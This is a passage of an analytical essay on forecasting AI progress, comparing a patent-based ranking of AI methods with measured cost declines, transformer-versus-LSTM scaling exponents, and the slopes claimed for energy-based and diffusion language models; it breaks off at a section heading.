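One ranking of AI methods comes close to a fair test because it includes slow improvers as well as fast ones. In *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) used US patents granted up to September 2020 to estimate k for dozens of AI methods and applications. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so their ranking can be compared with what followed.

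They wanted a rate so they could avoid "being deceived by the current observed state of affairs" when comparing competing methods. They had in mind the current favorite, deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers. It had been so successful that people sometimes equated it with AI.

### Sorting 19,978 patents

No single patent class covers AI. The researchers first tried a search scheme from the World Intellectual Property Organization, but many of the most central patents it found had little to do with the method they were supposed to represent. They switched to a stricter scheme from the OECD, which counts a patent if it belongs to certain AI classes, belongs to a related class and contains an AI keyword, or contains three AI keywords. They also searched only the abstract and the legal claims, because many patents mention a method only as background.

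This left 19,978 patents, which they sorted by keyword into methods and applications. They then estimated each group's k from the centrality of the patents it cites, using the formula fitted to Magee's 30 measured domains.

| Category | Type | Estimated k | Implied gain in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based machine learning | Method | 0.92 | 2.5-fold |
| Multi-task learning | Method | 0.86 | 2.4-fold |
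| Logic programming | Method | 0.73 | 2.1-fold |
| Neural networks and deep learning | Method | Below average | |
| Natural language generation | Application | 1.96 | 7.1-fold |
| Predictive analytics | Application | 1.38 | 4.0-fold |
| Speech processing | Application | 0.72 | 2.1-fold |
| Robotics | Application | 0.59 | 1.8-fold |
| Computer vision | Application | 0.47 | 1.6-fold |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Application | 0.10 | 1.1-fold |

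Most of these values are higher than 0.651, the fastest rate among the 30 domains, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values themselves. The researchers called deep learning's low rank perhaps their most striking result.

### The case against deep learning in 2020

Rule-based machine learning finds many local rules, each covering part of the data, instead of one model for all of it. A program might learn one rule for predicting faults in hot machines and another for cold ones. People can read these rules. The method borrows from genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic and Bayesian networks. Rezazadegan and his colleagues attribute its high improvement rate to this borrowing, because they hold that a technology's progress depends more on how well it uses advances from other fields than on the effort spent on it. Multi-task learning trains a model on several problems at once, which saves computation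 and helps when data are scarce.

Their main objection to deep learning was that it needed too much computation. They cited an estimate by Thompson and colleagues that, in practice, improving a model's performance n-fold takes n⁹ times as much computing power. Doubling performance would then take 512 times as much, which corresponds to a β of only 0.11. They expected a bottleneck as progress in chips slowed, and advised deep learning researchers to borrow from rule-based methods. They also recommended using the ranking to help decide which methods to invest in.

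They admit that validating the results is "tricky", because AI has no agreed measure of performance. A good one would have to cover accuracy, speed, energy use, how easily people can understand a decision, and more. They instead checked whether the rates made sense given such criteria and general principles, including the one about borrowing.

This is a weak check, since the principles could have explained the opposite result almost as well. The researchers' citation analysis found that neural network patents cite many other methods, including fuzzy logic, logic programming and reinforcement learning. If deep learning had ranked first, they could have attributed that to its borrowing from other methods.

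### The falling cost of a given score

Deep learning kept improving after 2020. The research organization Epoch AI has measured its progress by the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That is a 13-fold drop each year, or a k of about 2.56.

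*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did as well for $0.0004 a question. Both models, like all the leading language models, are deep learning systems.

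The rate varied widely around this average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a range of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on one of the mathematics tests hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

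### Algorithms, hardware and spending

A price can fall because methods improve, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept lower profits. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of words) it used by the token price at the time, and tracked the models with the best combinations of score and cost. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

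To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and which should therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year (k = 1.1), which they attribute to better algorithms, defined broadly to include better training data. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms thus account for roughly half to two-thirds of the total fall. The k for algorithms is slightly above the 0.92 estimated from patents for rule-based machine learning.

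The 3-fold figure may be somewhat too high. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running AI agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips, so anyone who measures hardware by raw computation alone will credit algorithms with some of the gain from better hardware.

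The effect of better algorithms is also hard to separate from the effect of spending. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little or even do harm in small training runs, but become more useful as runs grow. Companies that had spent less on training would have gained less from the same algorithms.

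Spending played a large part in raising the top scores. Gundlach and his colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast when they held the cost of running the models fixed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation has been growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, which puts g between 1.1 and 1.4. If that spending were a fair measure of effort, an algorithmic k of 1.1 would imply a β of 0.8 to 1.0. This is little more than a guess, because much of the money pays for serving customers.

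A broader index shows a much slower fall in prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared list prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for each model's capability. These prices fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (0.51 in natural logarithms, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but the data for this covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they cannot be used to test the 13-fold figure.

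| Source | What it measures | Fall per year | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Lowest cost of a fixed score | 13-fold | 2.56 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score, best models | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6–2.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The part due to algorithms | 3-fold | 1.1 |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability, all models | 1.7-fold | 0.51 |

Roodman's estimate is the most comparable to the rates behind the patent formula, because Magee's group also follows record-setting performances and does not remove the effect of cheaper components. By his estimate, deep learning improved about four times as fast as optical telecommunication, the fastest-improving of the 30 domains. On Zhu's measure, deep learning would still rank as fast, about level with wireless telecommunication.

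### Did the rate fail, or the patents?

The measured records suggest that deep learning improved quickly, so its success is consistent with improvement rate being a useful signal. The problem lies mainly in using patents to estimate that rate. The patents may have given such a poor estimate for several reasons, some more convincing than others.

Patents lag research. Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, which left about three years for the patent office to grant patents that built on it. The centrality measure is based on cited patents, which are older still, so it could hardly have registered the transformer's effect. But deep learning had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012, and eight years should have been enough for some of that success to show up. Old patents may also have pulled the average down, since neural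 networks had long periods of slow progress and the formula gives those years equal weight. Age can't be the whole explanation, however, because logic programming is just as old and scored 0.73.

**Much AI work is never patented.** Nobody patented backpropagation, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks, and companies have given away important software such as Meta's PyTorch. The patent network omits lines of invention that run through such work. This would lower deep learning's rank only if its researchers patented less than those in other branches of AI. That is plausible, but Rezazadegan and his colleagues did not measure it. Much of deep learning's progress also came from training similar networks on more data with more chips, which leaves no patent because a decision to spend more is not an invention.

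The researchers preferred patents to scientific papers because the law requires patent applicants to cite earlier work, while scientists cite loosely and often cite themselves. But Pioneer often cited its own corn patents, which suggests the difference is smaller than the researchers thought. They propose adding research papers in future work, which seems the obvious improvement.

**The choice of patents matters.** *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of identifying AI patents granted in the United States from 1990 to 2019. Together the methods found 732,000 patents, but only 1.37% of these were found by all four. Two methods showed AI patenting slowing in recent years, while the other two showed it accelerating.

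Rezazadegan and his colleagues checked their set of patents against one of these methods, developed at the US Patent Office, and found that it also classified more than 87% of them as AI. This suggests that most of their patents were relevant, but gives little indication of how many relevant ones they missed. The Patent Office method finds about 595,000 AI patents, roughly 30 times as many as they used. Another equally reasonable search might have produced a different ranking, and they did not report trying one on the same AI methods.

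**The labels overlap.** Multi-task learning, which ranked second among the methods, is a way of training a model, and that model is often a neural network. The study found that some of deep learning's largest overlaps were with multi-task learning. A modern language model translates, summarizes and answers questions with the same network, so its success could be credited to either method. An investor who backed multi-task learning in 2020 might have ended up funding deep learning and made a good return.

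But rule-based machine learning, at the top of the list, shared few patents with neural networks, so overlap cannot justify its position. None of the leading AI systems of 2026 is mainly a rule-based learner. Rule-based learning also had far fewer patents than deep learning, so a few very central ones could raise its average. The researchers acknowledge that an AI patent usually applies AI to some other technology, and that the patent's centrality may come from that technology instead.

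**Deep learning drove the gains in language.** The study assessed deep learning's uses in language and vision under those applications, and its rank as a method reflects only patents that name neural networks or related terms. A patent on generating text with a neural network may therefore have counted only toward text generation. This explanation fits the results best because it accounts for both the high rank of text generation and the low rank of deep learning. It also means that the study would have helped someone choose an application but misled someone choosing a method.

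### What the ranking got right

The study is more defensible than its verdict on deep learning suggests. Using patents granted no later than September 2020, it ranked natural language generation first among all the applications, and text generation has since become one of the most widely used applications of AI. The researchers submitted their article in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they revised it afterwards and knew about the boom by the time it was published. The low rates for robotics and brain-computer interfaces also look sensible, since interacting physical parts tend to slow improvement and experiments on living brains are expensive. AI as a whole ranked second only to optical telecommunication, so the patent data did show that the field was improving very fast.

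Their worry about computation was also partly justified. Progress has needed enormous increases in spending, and Gundlach's results suggest that scores on at least one important test would have risen much more slowly without them. But they underestimated how long companies would be willing and able to keep paying. They had argued that extra spending cannot speed up a technology with a low improvement rate. If deep learning was such a technology, that claim is hard to reconcile with what happened.

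The lack of an agreed metric also makes it harder to prove them wrong. Suppose performance grows as the ninth root of computation, as in the estimate they cite. An algorithm that cuts the computation needed for a given result to a third then raises performance at equal computation by only 13%, because the ninth root of 3 is 1.13. The same advance gives a k of 1.10 if one measures the computation needed and 0.12 if one measures performance. Deep learning might be below average on the second kind of measure, or on how easily people can understand its decisions. But the ranking does not specify which kind of performance it forecasts, so its rates of improvement are of little use to a funder.

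Rule-based machine learning also has no measured record over the same years. Its true rate could have been 0.92, starting from so low a level that few people noticed. Without that record, we cannot conclude from the episode that a higher measured rate would have picked the winner. By 2020 deep learning already had the best results on many tasks, so a funder who ignored rates and backed the current leader would have chosen correctly.

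## The transformer and the LSTM: an advantage that grows with scale

Researchers can compare two AI methods without patents or price records by training both at several sizes and measuring how quickly each improves with more computation. This can take days instead of years. Researchers have compared the transformer in this way with the LSTM, the design it replaced in language models.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Anything it needs from the start of a passage has to be carried through every step in between. A transformer uses attention, which lets each token draw directly on any earlier one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that LSTMs predict tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers do, but fall behind on later ones.

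### The scaling law

To measure a language model's error, researchers take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The result is called the loss. At a loss of 5.3, a model is as uncertain as someone choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens. As training computation grows, the loss usually follows

L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

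where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because most sentences could continue in several ways. It should depend only on the text. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant A is its size when C is 1, and the scaling exponent α is how steeply it falls. With an α of 0.1, ten times as much computation removes about a fifth of the reducible loss.

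If performance is the inverse of the reducible loss and effort is training computation, α is the returns to effort. This definition of effort is narrow, so α shows what a larger training run would achieve, but not what more research on the design would.

A design with a higher A and a higher α than its rival performs worse in small tests but better in large ones. Suppose L∞ is 2 and C is measured in multiples of a small test run. The incumbent has an A of 3 and an α of 0.10, while the challenger has an A of 4 and an α of 0.15.

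| Computation | Incumbent's loss | Challenger's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 3.89 | 4.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.19 | 3.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.75 | 2.50 |

The curves cross at about 315 times the computation of the small run. An early sign of this is that the ratio of the reducible losses falls from 1.33 in the first row to 1.06 in the second. If the exponents were equal, the ratio would stay at 1.33, although the gap between the losses would still narrow.

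### Measuring the two slopes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Their transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the same collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens.

The learning rate sets how much a model changes at each training step, and a badly chosen one can make a good design look poor. For each design, the researchers therefore tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They also trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop too early.

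They recorded the loss throughout each run and kept a point only if no other run of the same design had reached a lower loss with the same computation or less. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the remaining losses and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes, starting at 10^16 operations.

| Design | A | α | Reducible loss removed by tenfold computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19.3% |
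| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14.3% |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 (a total of 4.4). The researchers estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of computation common in 2017.

The growth follows from the exponents. To match the LSTM's loss, the transformer needs computation proportional only to the LSTM's computation raised to the power 0.067/0.093, or 0.72. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as the LSTM's computation to the power 0.28, nearly doubling each time the LSTM's computation rises tenfold.

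The two larger figures depend on extrapolating the LSTM's fitted line beyond the measured runs. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, but the line reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 at about 8 × 10^17. The 77-fold figure requires extrapolating even further, although it is close to earlier estimates that the researchers cite, of 60-fold and of 20- to 50-fold.

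Some features of the experiment could bias the slopes. The transformer is stronger on later tokens, and the passages were only 128 tokens long, so the experiment may understate its advantage. On the other hand, the LSTMs' training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which limited how well they could learn long connections. Researchers have also spent years working out how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and his colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. They cite some independent support for the general result, a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for transformers.

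### What an observer in 2017 would have seen

The transformer has the worse A, but its line crosses the LSTM's at about 10^13 operations, a thousandth of the compute at which the fitted data begin. The transformer was therefore ahead throughout the measured range, and someone who ran one small test in 2017 would probably have chosen it without knowing its slope.

The observer would have badly underestimated its value, though. The 7.9-fold figure includes improvements made after 2017. On the fitted lines, these account for a factor of 1.33 at the same loss, which leaves an advantage of about 5.9-fold for an early transformer. In individual training runs, the modern transformer's advantage is 5.9-fold and the later improvements account for a factor of 2.7, which leaves only 2.2-fold for the early transformer.

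A two- to sixfold advantage would have been easy to dismiss as the result of poor LSTM tuning. The recommended LSTM recipe in 2017 used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorization. Dropout hurt performance on web text. Removing it lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, which is equivalent to using about eight times as much computation on the LSTM's fitted line, so this one setting mattered as much as the whole difference between the designs at that scale.

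The observer could have seen from the slope that the transformer's advantage was growing, which a fixed handicap on the LSTM cannot explain. The slope could also have been used to estimate roughly how much it was growing. Gundlach and his colleagues extend their lines to the amount of computation used by leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers produced a 352-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, that is 72% of the algorithmic progress they account for.

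The experiment would have been affordable in 2017, when Nvidia introduced the V100, since the final runs took three days on eight of those chips. But few people would have thought to run it, because one of the first large studies of scaling, published that year, reported that exponents hardly differed between model designs.

Anyone who did run it should not have trusted the forecast too far, because a small error in a slope becomes a large one over six orders of magnitude. The researchers estimate that all the changes they studied made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. This estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed.

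### Changes that save the same fraction at every scale

Most of the other changes they tested shifted the line without making it steeper. Using AdamW, a standard optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters), instead of the older stochastic gradient descent reduced training computation by a factor of 1.67. When they repeated the comparison across sizes, the two lines were nearly parallel. A better way of encoding word positions reduced computation by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17. The choice among three learning-rate schedules made less than a 5% difference.

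Multiplying the individual savings from the four changes that separate the early transformer from the modern one gives a 3.55-fold saving, but together the changes saved only 1.33-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it. A test that swaps one component at a time can therefore exaggerate what each one contributes.

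The early and modern transformers also have slightly different exponents, 0.089 and 0.093. The researchers don't treat this difference as real, although it is larger than the errors they report for the fits. They are probably right, because those errors reflect only the scatter of points around a line, not mistakes in tuning.

The distinction between a shift and a steeper slope also affects yearly rates. Gundlach and his colleagues consider a series of transformers with one fixed improvement, trained with more computation each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because the improvement saves the same factor of two every year. The 63% comes entirely from companies spending more on a design with a better exponent, not from any new invention.

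### Steeper slopes that did not pay off

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested ten designs, most of them variants of the transformer, in more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the best-performing design changed with scale. The ordinary transformer generally improved fastest as scale increased, even though other designs beat it at some sizes.

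One of their designs, the Evolved Transformer, shows the danger of small tests. Produced by an automated search, it started slightly ahead on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and then fell behind.

| Size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

Choosing by slope works less well for other designs. MoS-Transformer, a variant that mixes several output distributions, had a slope of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary transformer, but its loss was lower at all five sizes. If the ordinary transformer does overtake it, that happens beyond 2.9 billion parameters, so MoS-Transformer was the better choice for smaller models.

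The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, had a slope of just 0.23. But Tay and his colleagues warn that they scaled its largest version badly. Over the four smaller sizes, its score improved at least as steeply as the ordinary transformer's did over a similar range of computation. Many leading language models now use mixtures of experts, so a funder who relied on the published slope would have rejected a successful idea because of one poor run.

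Poor initial performance can also make a slope look good. The Universal Transformer, which reuses the same layers, scored worse than the ordinary transformer at every size but had a slope of 0.50. Tay and his colleagues fitted straight lines without subtracting an irreducible loss, so a design that starts further above that loss has more room for easy improvement.

### When two exponents are comparable

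The slope of 0.54 in that study and the 0.093 that Gundlach and his colleagues found both describe transformers, but they measure different things. Such mismatches are common, and several recent papers show that they can have large effects.

The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on how error is measured. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 small image classifiers of two designs. They fitted exponents of 0.156 and 0.106 to the designs' error rates (the share of images misclassified), but 0.84 and 0.30 to the training loss of the same models. Comparing one design's error rate with the other's loss could therefore reverse the ranking. The exponents also changed as the models grew, and by the largest size one design had almost stopped improving, with a local exponent of 0.006.

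Researchers also fit exponents against different quantities. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of specialized machine-learning models, found four scaling studies of models for tables, time series and graphs, and no two of them used the same quantity, range and baseline. Some used the number of parameters, others the amount of data, and the graph study found that depth mattered most. He argues that these exponents cannot be pooled. (He also describes the best-scaling design as changing with size in the study by Tay and colleagues, but what changed there was the best-performing design.)

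Even when loss is plotted against computation, the exponent depends on the text used. Gundlach and his colleagues note that another group's large study of transformers found an exponent of 0.154, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. That differs from their own 0.093 by more than twice the gap they found between the transformer and the LSTM. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects values of a related exponent, which describes how the best model size grows with computation. DeepSeek used the same method on three sets of text and found values from 0.450 to 0.578.

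A fair comparison therefore needs the same data, error measure, range of computation and care in tuning. Even then, exponents fitted separately can be unstable. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites a study of optimizers in which one shared exponent produced more reliable forecasts than a separate exponent for each. It also lists an experiment in which different designs of atomic-force models had different exponents on the same data and task.

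Rezaee recommends tracking the difference in loss between two designs as they are scaled up. This avoids comparing exponents from unrelated studies, but it can hide a growing advantage. In the fits by Gundlach and his colleagues, the gap between the LSTM and the transformer is about 0.56 at both 10^16 and 10^22 operations. Over the same range, the transformer's saving in computation rises from about 7-fold to more than 300-fold, because each further reduction in loss takes much more computation. For a funder, the saving in computation is usually the more useful figure.

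### Growing a model during training

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that some design changes within the transformer family change the scaling exponent. Many researchers still assume that a new design changes only the constant in the scaling law.

They divided a transformer into a beginning, middle and end, and changed how it uses the middle. In looping, the model passes its data through the same middle layers more than once. In growth, it goes from two passes to four partway through training, either by reusing the same layers or by copying them and training the copies separately. They also tested a boundary operator, a small step that rescales the signal between the parts and adds back the output of the beginning.

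Each figure in the table is the computation a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss as a variant, divided by the computation the variant needs. The shared-weight figures at 10^18 operations and the looping figure at 10^20 follow from ratios the researchers report.

| Variant | At 10^18 operations | At 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers only | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
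| Operator and looping (shared weights) | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Operator and two passes with separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator and growth with shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Operator and growth with separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Adding layers alone gave a fixed saving. The operator and growth each improved the exponent, so their savings increased with scale. Looping alone added almost nothing to the operator. The researchers suspect that growth helps because a network learns simple patterns first and needs its full depth only later. Larger models have more layers, so they would waste more computation by using all of them from the start.

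To test the fitted line, they trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times as much computation as any run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They estimate its saving at 1.8-fold and expect a 2.7-fold saving at 10^25 operations, the scale of a modern training run. Both figures also depend on extrapolating the standard transformer's line, and the second extrapolates both lines by several more orders of magnitude. The improvement is also much smaller than the one from the LSTM to the transformer. The grown model's saving rises by about 10% for each tenfold increase in computation, whereas the transformer's saving over the LSTM nearly doubled.

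An advantage this small is easy to miss. When the researchers trained the version with the boundary operator using settings tuned for the standard transformer, its exponent was no longer better. Researchers usually test a new architecture with settings tuned for the established one, so a test that finds no difference in slope may only show that nobody has tuned the new architecture yet.

The value of looping also depends on how much training text is available. In the main experiments, the models always saw new text. When the researchers trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times, the best number of loops rose from about one to about seven as computation increased. Models with more loops then matched the best loss of a larger, carefully tuned model with 2.2 times less computation, apparently because loops add depth without adding parameters that can memorize the text.

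## Two challengers to the standard transformer judged by their slope

Growing and looping don't change the transformer's basic procedure, which is to read the text so far and predict the next token in one go. Two current challengers keep the transformer's layers but replace that procedure. An energy-based transformer starts with a rough guess at the next token and improves it in several steps, while a diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage. When training text is plentiful, both have needed about ten times as much computation as the standard transformer, or more, to do equally well, so part of the case for each is that it improves faster.

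### Scoring a guess and improving it

An energy-based model takes a context and a candidate answer and gives the pair a single number, the energy. Low energy means that the two fit together well. In language, the candidate is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, start from a random candidate and improve it by gradient descent:

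y_new = y − s·∇E(x, y)

Here x is the context, y is the candidate, s is the step size, and ∇E(x, y) is the direction in which a small change to the candidate raises the energy fastest. Stepping the opposite way lowers the energy. The network's parameters stay fixed during these steps. In training, the researchers compare the final candidate with the actual next token, then adjust the parameters so that the same steps would end closer to it.

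The idea rests on the view that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Confirming that a path leads out of a maze, for example, is easier than finding the path. A model that scores candidates can also take more steps on a difficult token, or try several starting points and keep the candidate with the lowest energy. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token.

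The extra steps add a lot of computation to training. One improvement step uses about 10 operations per parameter for each token instead of the usual 6, because training has to differentiate through a gradient. The sequence is also twice as long, since it holds a guess alongside each real token, and this doubles the count to 20. Most of the scaling experiments used two steps, so training took 40 operations per parameter for each real token, or 6.7 times the usual amount.

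### Where the 35% comes from

Gladstone and colleagues report that the energy-based design has a scaling rate up to 35% higher than the standard transformer's. They varied the amount of text, the batch size (how many passages the model processes before each update), the number of layers, the width of the layers, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. The energy-based design had the steeper slope on all six, but its advantage was over 30% for text and batch size and only slight for parameters and computation.

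The tests of text and batch size used the smallest model, which has 6 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. A longer run with 49 million parameters again produced a figure of up to 35%. The tests of parameters and computation used five sizes, from 6 million to 396 million parameters. The largest model listed anywhere in the paper has 708 million.

*Transformers Energized*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that between roughly 10^16 and 10^20 operations, the energy-based models needed about 10 times as much computation as the standard transformer to reach the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss). But their perplexity improved 3% faster as computation grew.

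The 35% and 3% figures differ because the test that added more text kept the model small. The longer training run used about 2,700 tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation is 20. A small transformer trained on that much text gains little from more, so its curve flattens. An energy-based model of the same size uses several times as much computation per token, which may be why its curve flattens later. But anyone with computation to spare would normally train a larger transformer instead, and the 3% figure applies to that case.

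Even the 3% may not reflect a better exponent. In one comparison at equal size and equal text, the energy-based model did worse, with a perplexity of 33.43 against the standard transformer's 31.36. If both had the same scaling exponent and an irreducible loss of 1.9, the value that Gundlach and his colleagues used for other text, the energy-based model's perplexity would fall about 4% faster because it has more reducible loss left. A small starting value similarly made laboratory solar cells appear to improve faster.

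### A thousand times more text, a thousand times more parameters

Gladstone and colleagues expect their design to do significantly better than the standard transformer at the scale of modern language models, which have about 1,000 times as many parameters and 1,000 times as much training text. Training at that scale therefore takes about a million times as much computation.

Whether the expectation is reasonable depends on which slope one extrapolates. Suppose perplexity follows a power law in computation for both designs, and the energy-based one starts out needing 10 times as much computation as the transformer to reach the same perplexity. If its exponent is 1.03 times as large, that ratio falls in inverse proportion to the transformer's computation raised to the power 1 − 1/1.03, or 0.029. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation then reduces the ratio by only 6.5%.

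| Advantage in exponent | Growth in computation before the designs are level | Energy-based computation relative to the transformer's, after a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10^34-fold | 6.7 times |
| 10% | 10^11-fold | 2.8 times |
| 20% | 10^6-fold | Equal |
| 35% | About 7,000-fold | 0.28 times |

The forecast requires an advantage of about 20% per operation, and none of the language results at equal computation come close to that. An advantage of 35% would support the forecast, but with 3% the challenger would still be well behind at any scale anyone could build. The five model sizes can't fix the slope precisely enough to rule out 10%, but that would also be too small.

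The researchers have some grounds for expecting the slope to improve. They copied most of their settings from work on standard transformers, which probably disadvantages the new design. They also could not train stably with more than two or three steps, and they suspect more steps would help. These are reasons to run another experiment with better settings, but they are not evidence of what it would find.

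The model's two main advantages also come mostly from different versions of it. Many of the scaling experiments used a version tuned for stable training. The experiments on extra steps after training used another version, with random noise and varying step sizes, which started from a higher loss. In a side-by-side test, this second version improved at the same rate or slightly faster, so the slope may carry over, but a user who wants both benefits would have to accept the higher starting loss.

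### What other groups have found

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the language result or a larger run of the same design. The original experiments stayed below 10^21 operations. Several related models provide partial evidence.

*OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in spirit. Its model uses a single energy step to adjust a hidden vector, and an ordinary output layer then predicts the token. The trained models had 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters and saw up to 10 billion tokens. They had lower error than GPT-style transformers of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and the advantage grew with both model size and amount of text.

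This is encouraging if text is scarce, but probably not if computation is. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for one of its text collections, which put the saving anywhere from 10% to 50% of the tokens. During training, the model processes the text and the hidden vectors as one sequence of double length, so each token takes at least twice as much computation, even before the energy step. The largest reported saving would therefore barely offset the longer sequence. Pu and colleagues also plot error at fixed amounts of computation, but only for their own design.

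Another result casts doubt on the value of choosing the candidate with the lowest energy. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) gave an energy-based transformer eight candidates for each prediction and kept the one with the lowest total energy. This lowered perplexity by 0.020% on 7.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. Gladstone and colleagues had reported gains of 10% to 14% from a similar procedure, but on unfamiliar material and with a model trained for about ten times as many steps. They found that the benefit grows as the material becomes less familiar and as the model is trained for longer. The two results can therefore both be right, but the benefit looks much narrower than the larger figure suggests.

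Results from a rival energy-based language model also give little support to the idea that gradient descent is the best way to produce an answer. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model's processing becomes gradient descent under certain conditions, but reports that those conditions do not necessarily give the best-performing models.

### Filling in hidden words

Diffusion language models have a larger body of evidence. In the most common kind, masked diffusion, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and the model predicts them from the tokens that remain on both sides. To write, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over a series of steps, often several at a time. The standard method, next-word prediction, has to produce tokens one by one from left to right. Yuan, Li and colleagues point out in *Discrete Diffusion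 Models* (2026) that it also cannot revise a token it has already produced.

Masked diffusion also can't change a token once it has filled a position. Uniform diffusion avoids this by replacing tokens with random other tokens instead of hiding them. The model then has to identify which tokens are wrong as well as predict what should be there, which is harder to learn but lets it revise earlier tokens.

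A diffusion model gets more training out of the same text by hiding tokens at random. Next-word prediction learns from the same ten beginnings of a ten-token sentence on every pass. There are 1,024 ways to hide some, all or none of those tokens, so a diffusion model rarely trains on the same version twice. But it has to learn to predict tokens in every order, including many that are harder than left to right, and each pass gives it feedback only on the hidden tokens.

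### When text runs out

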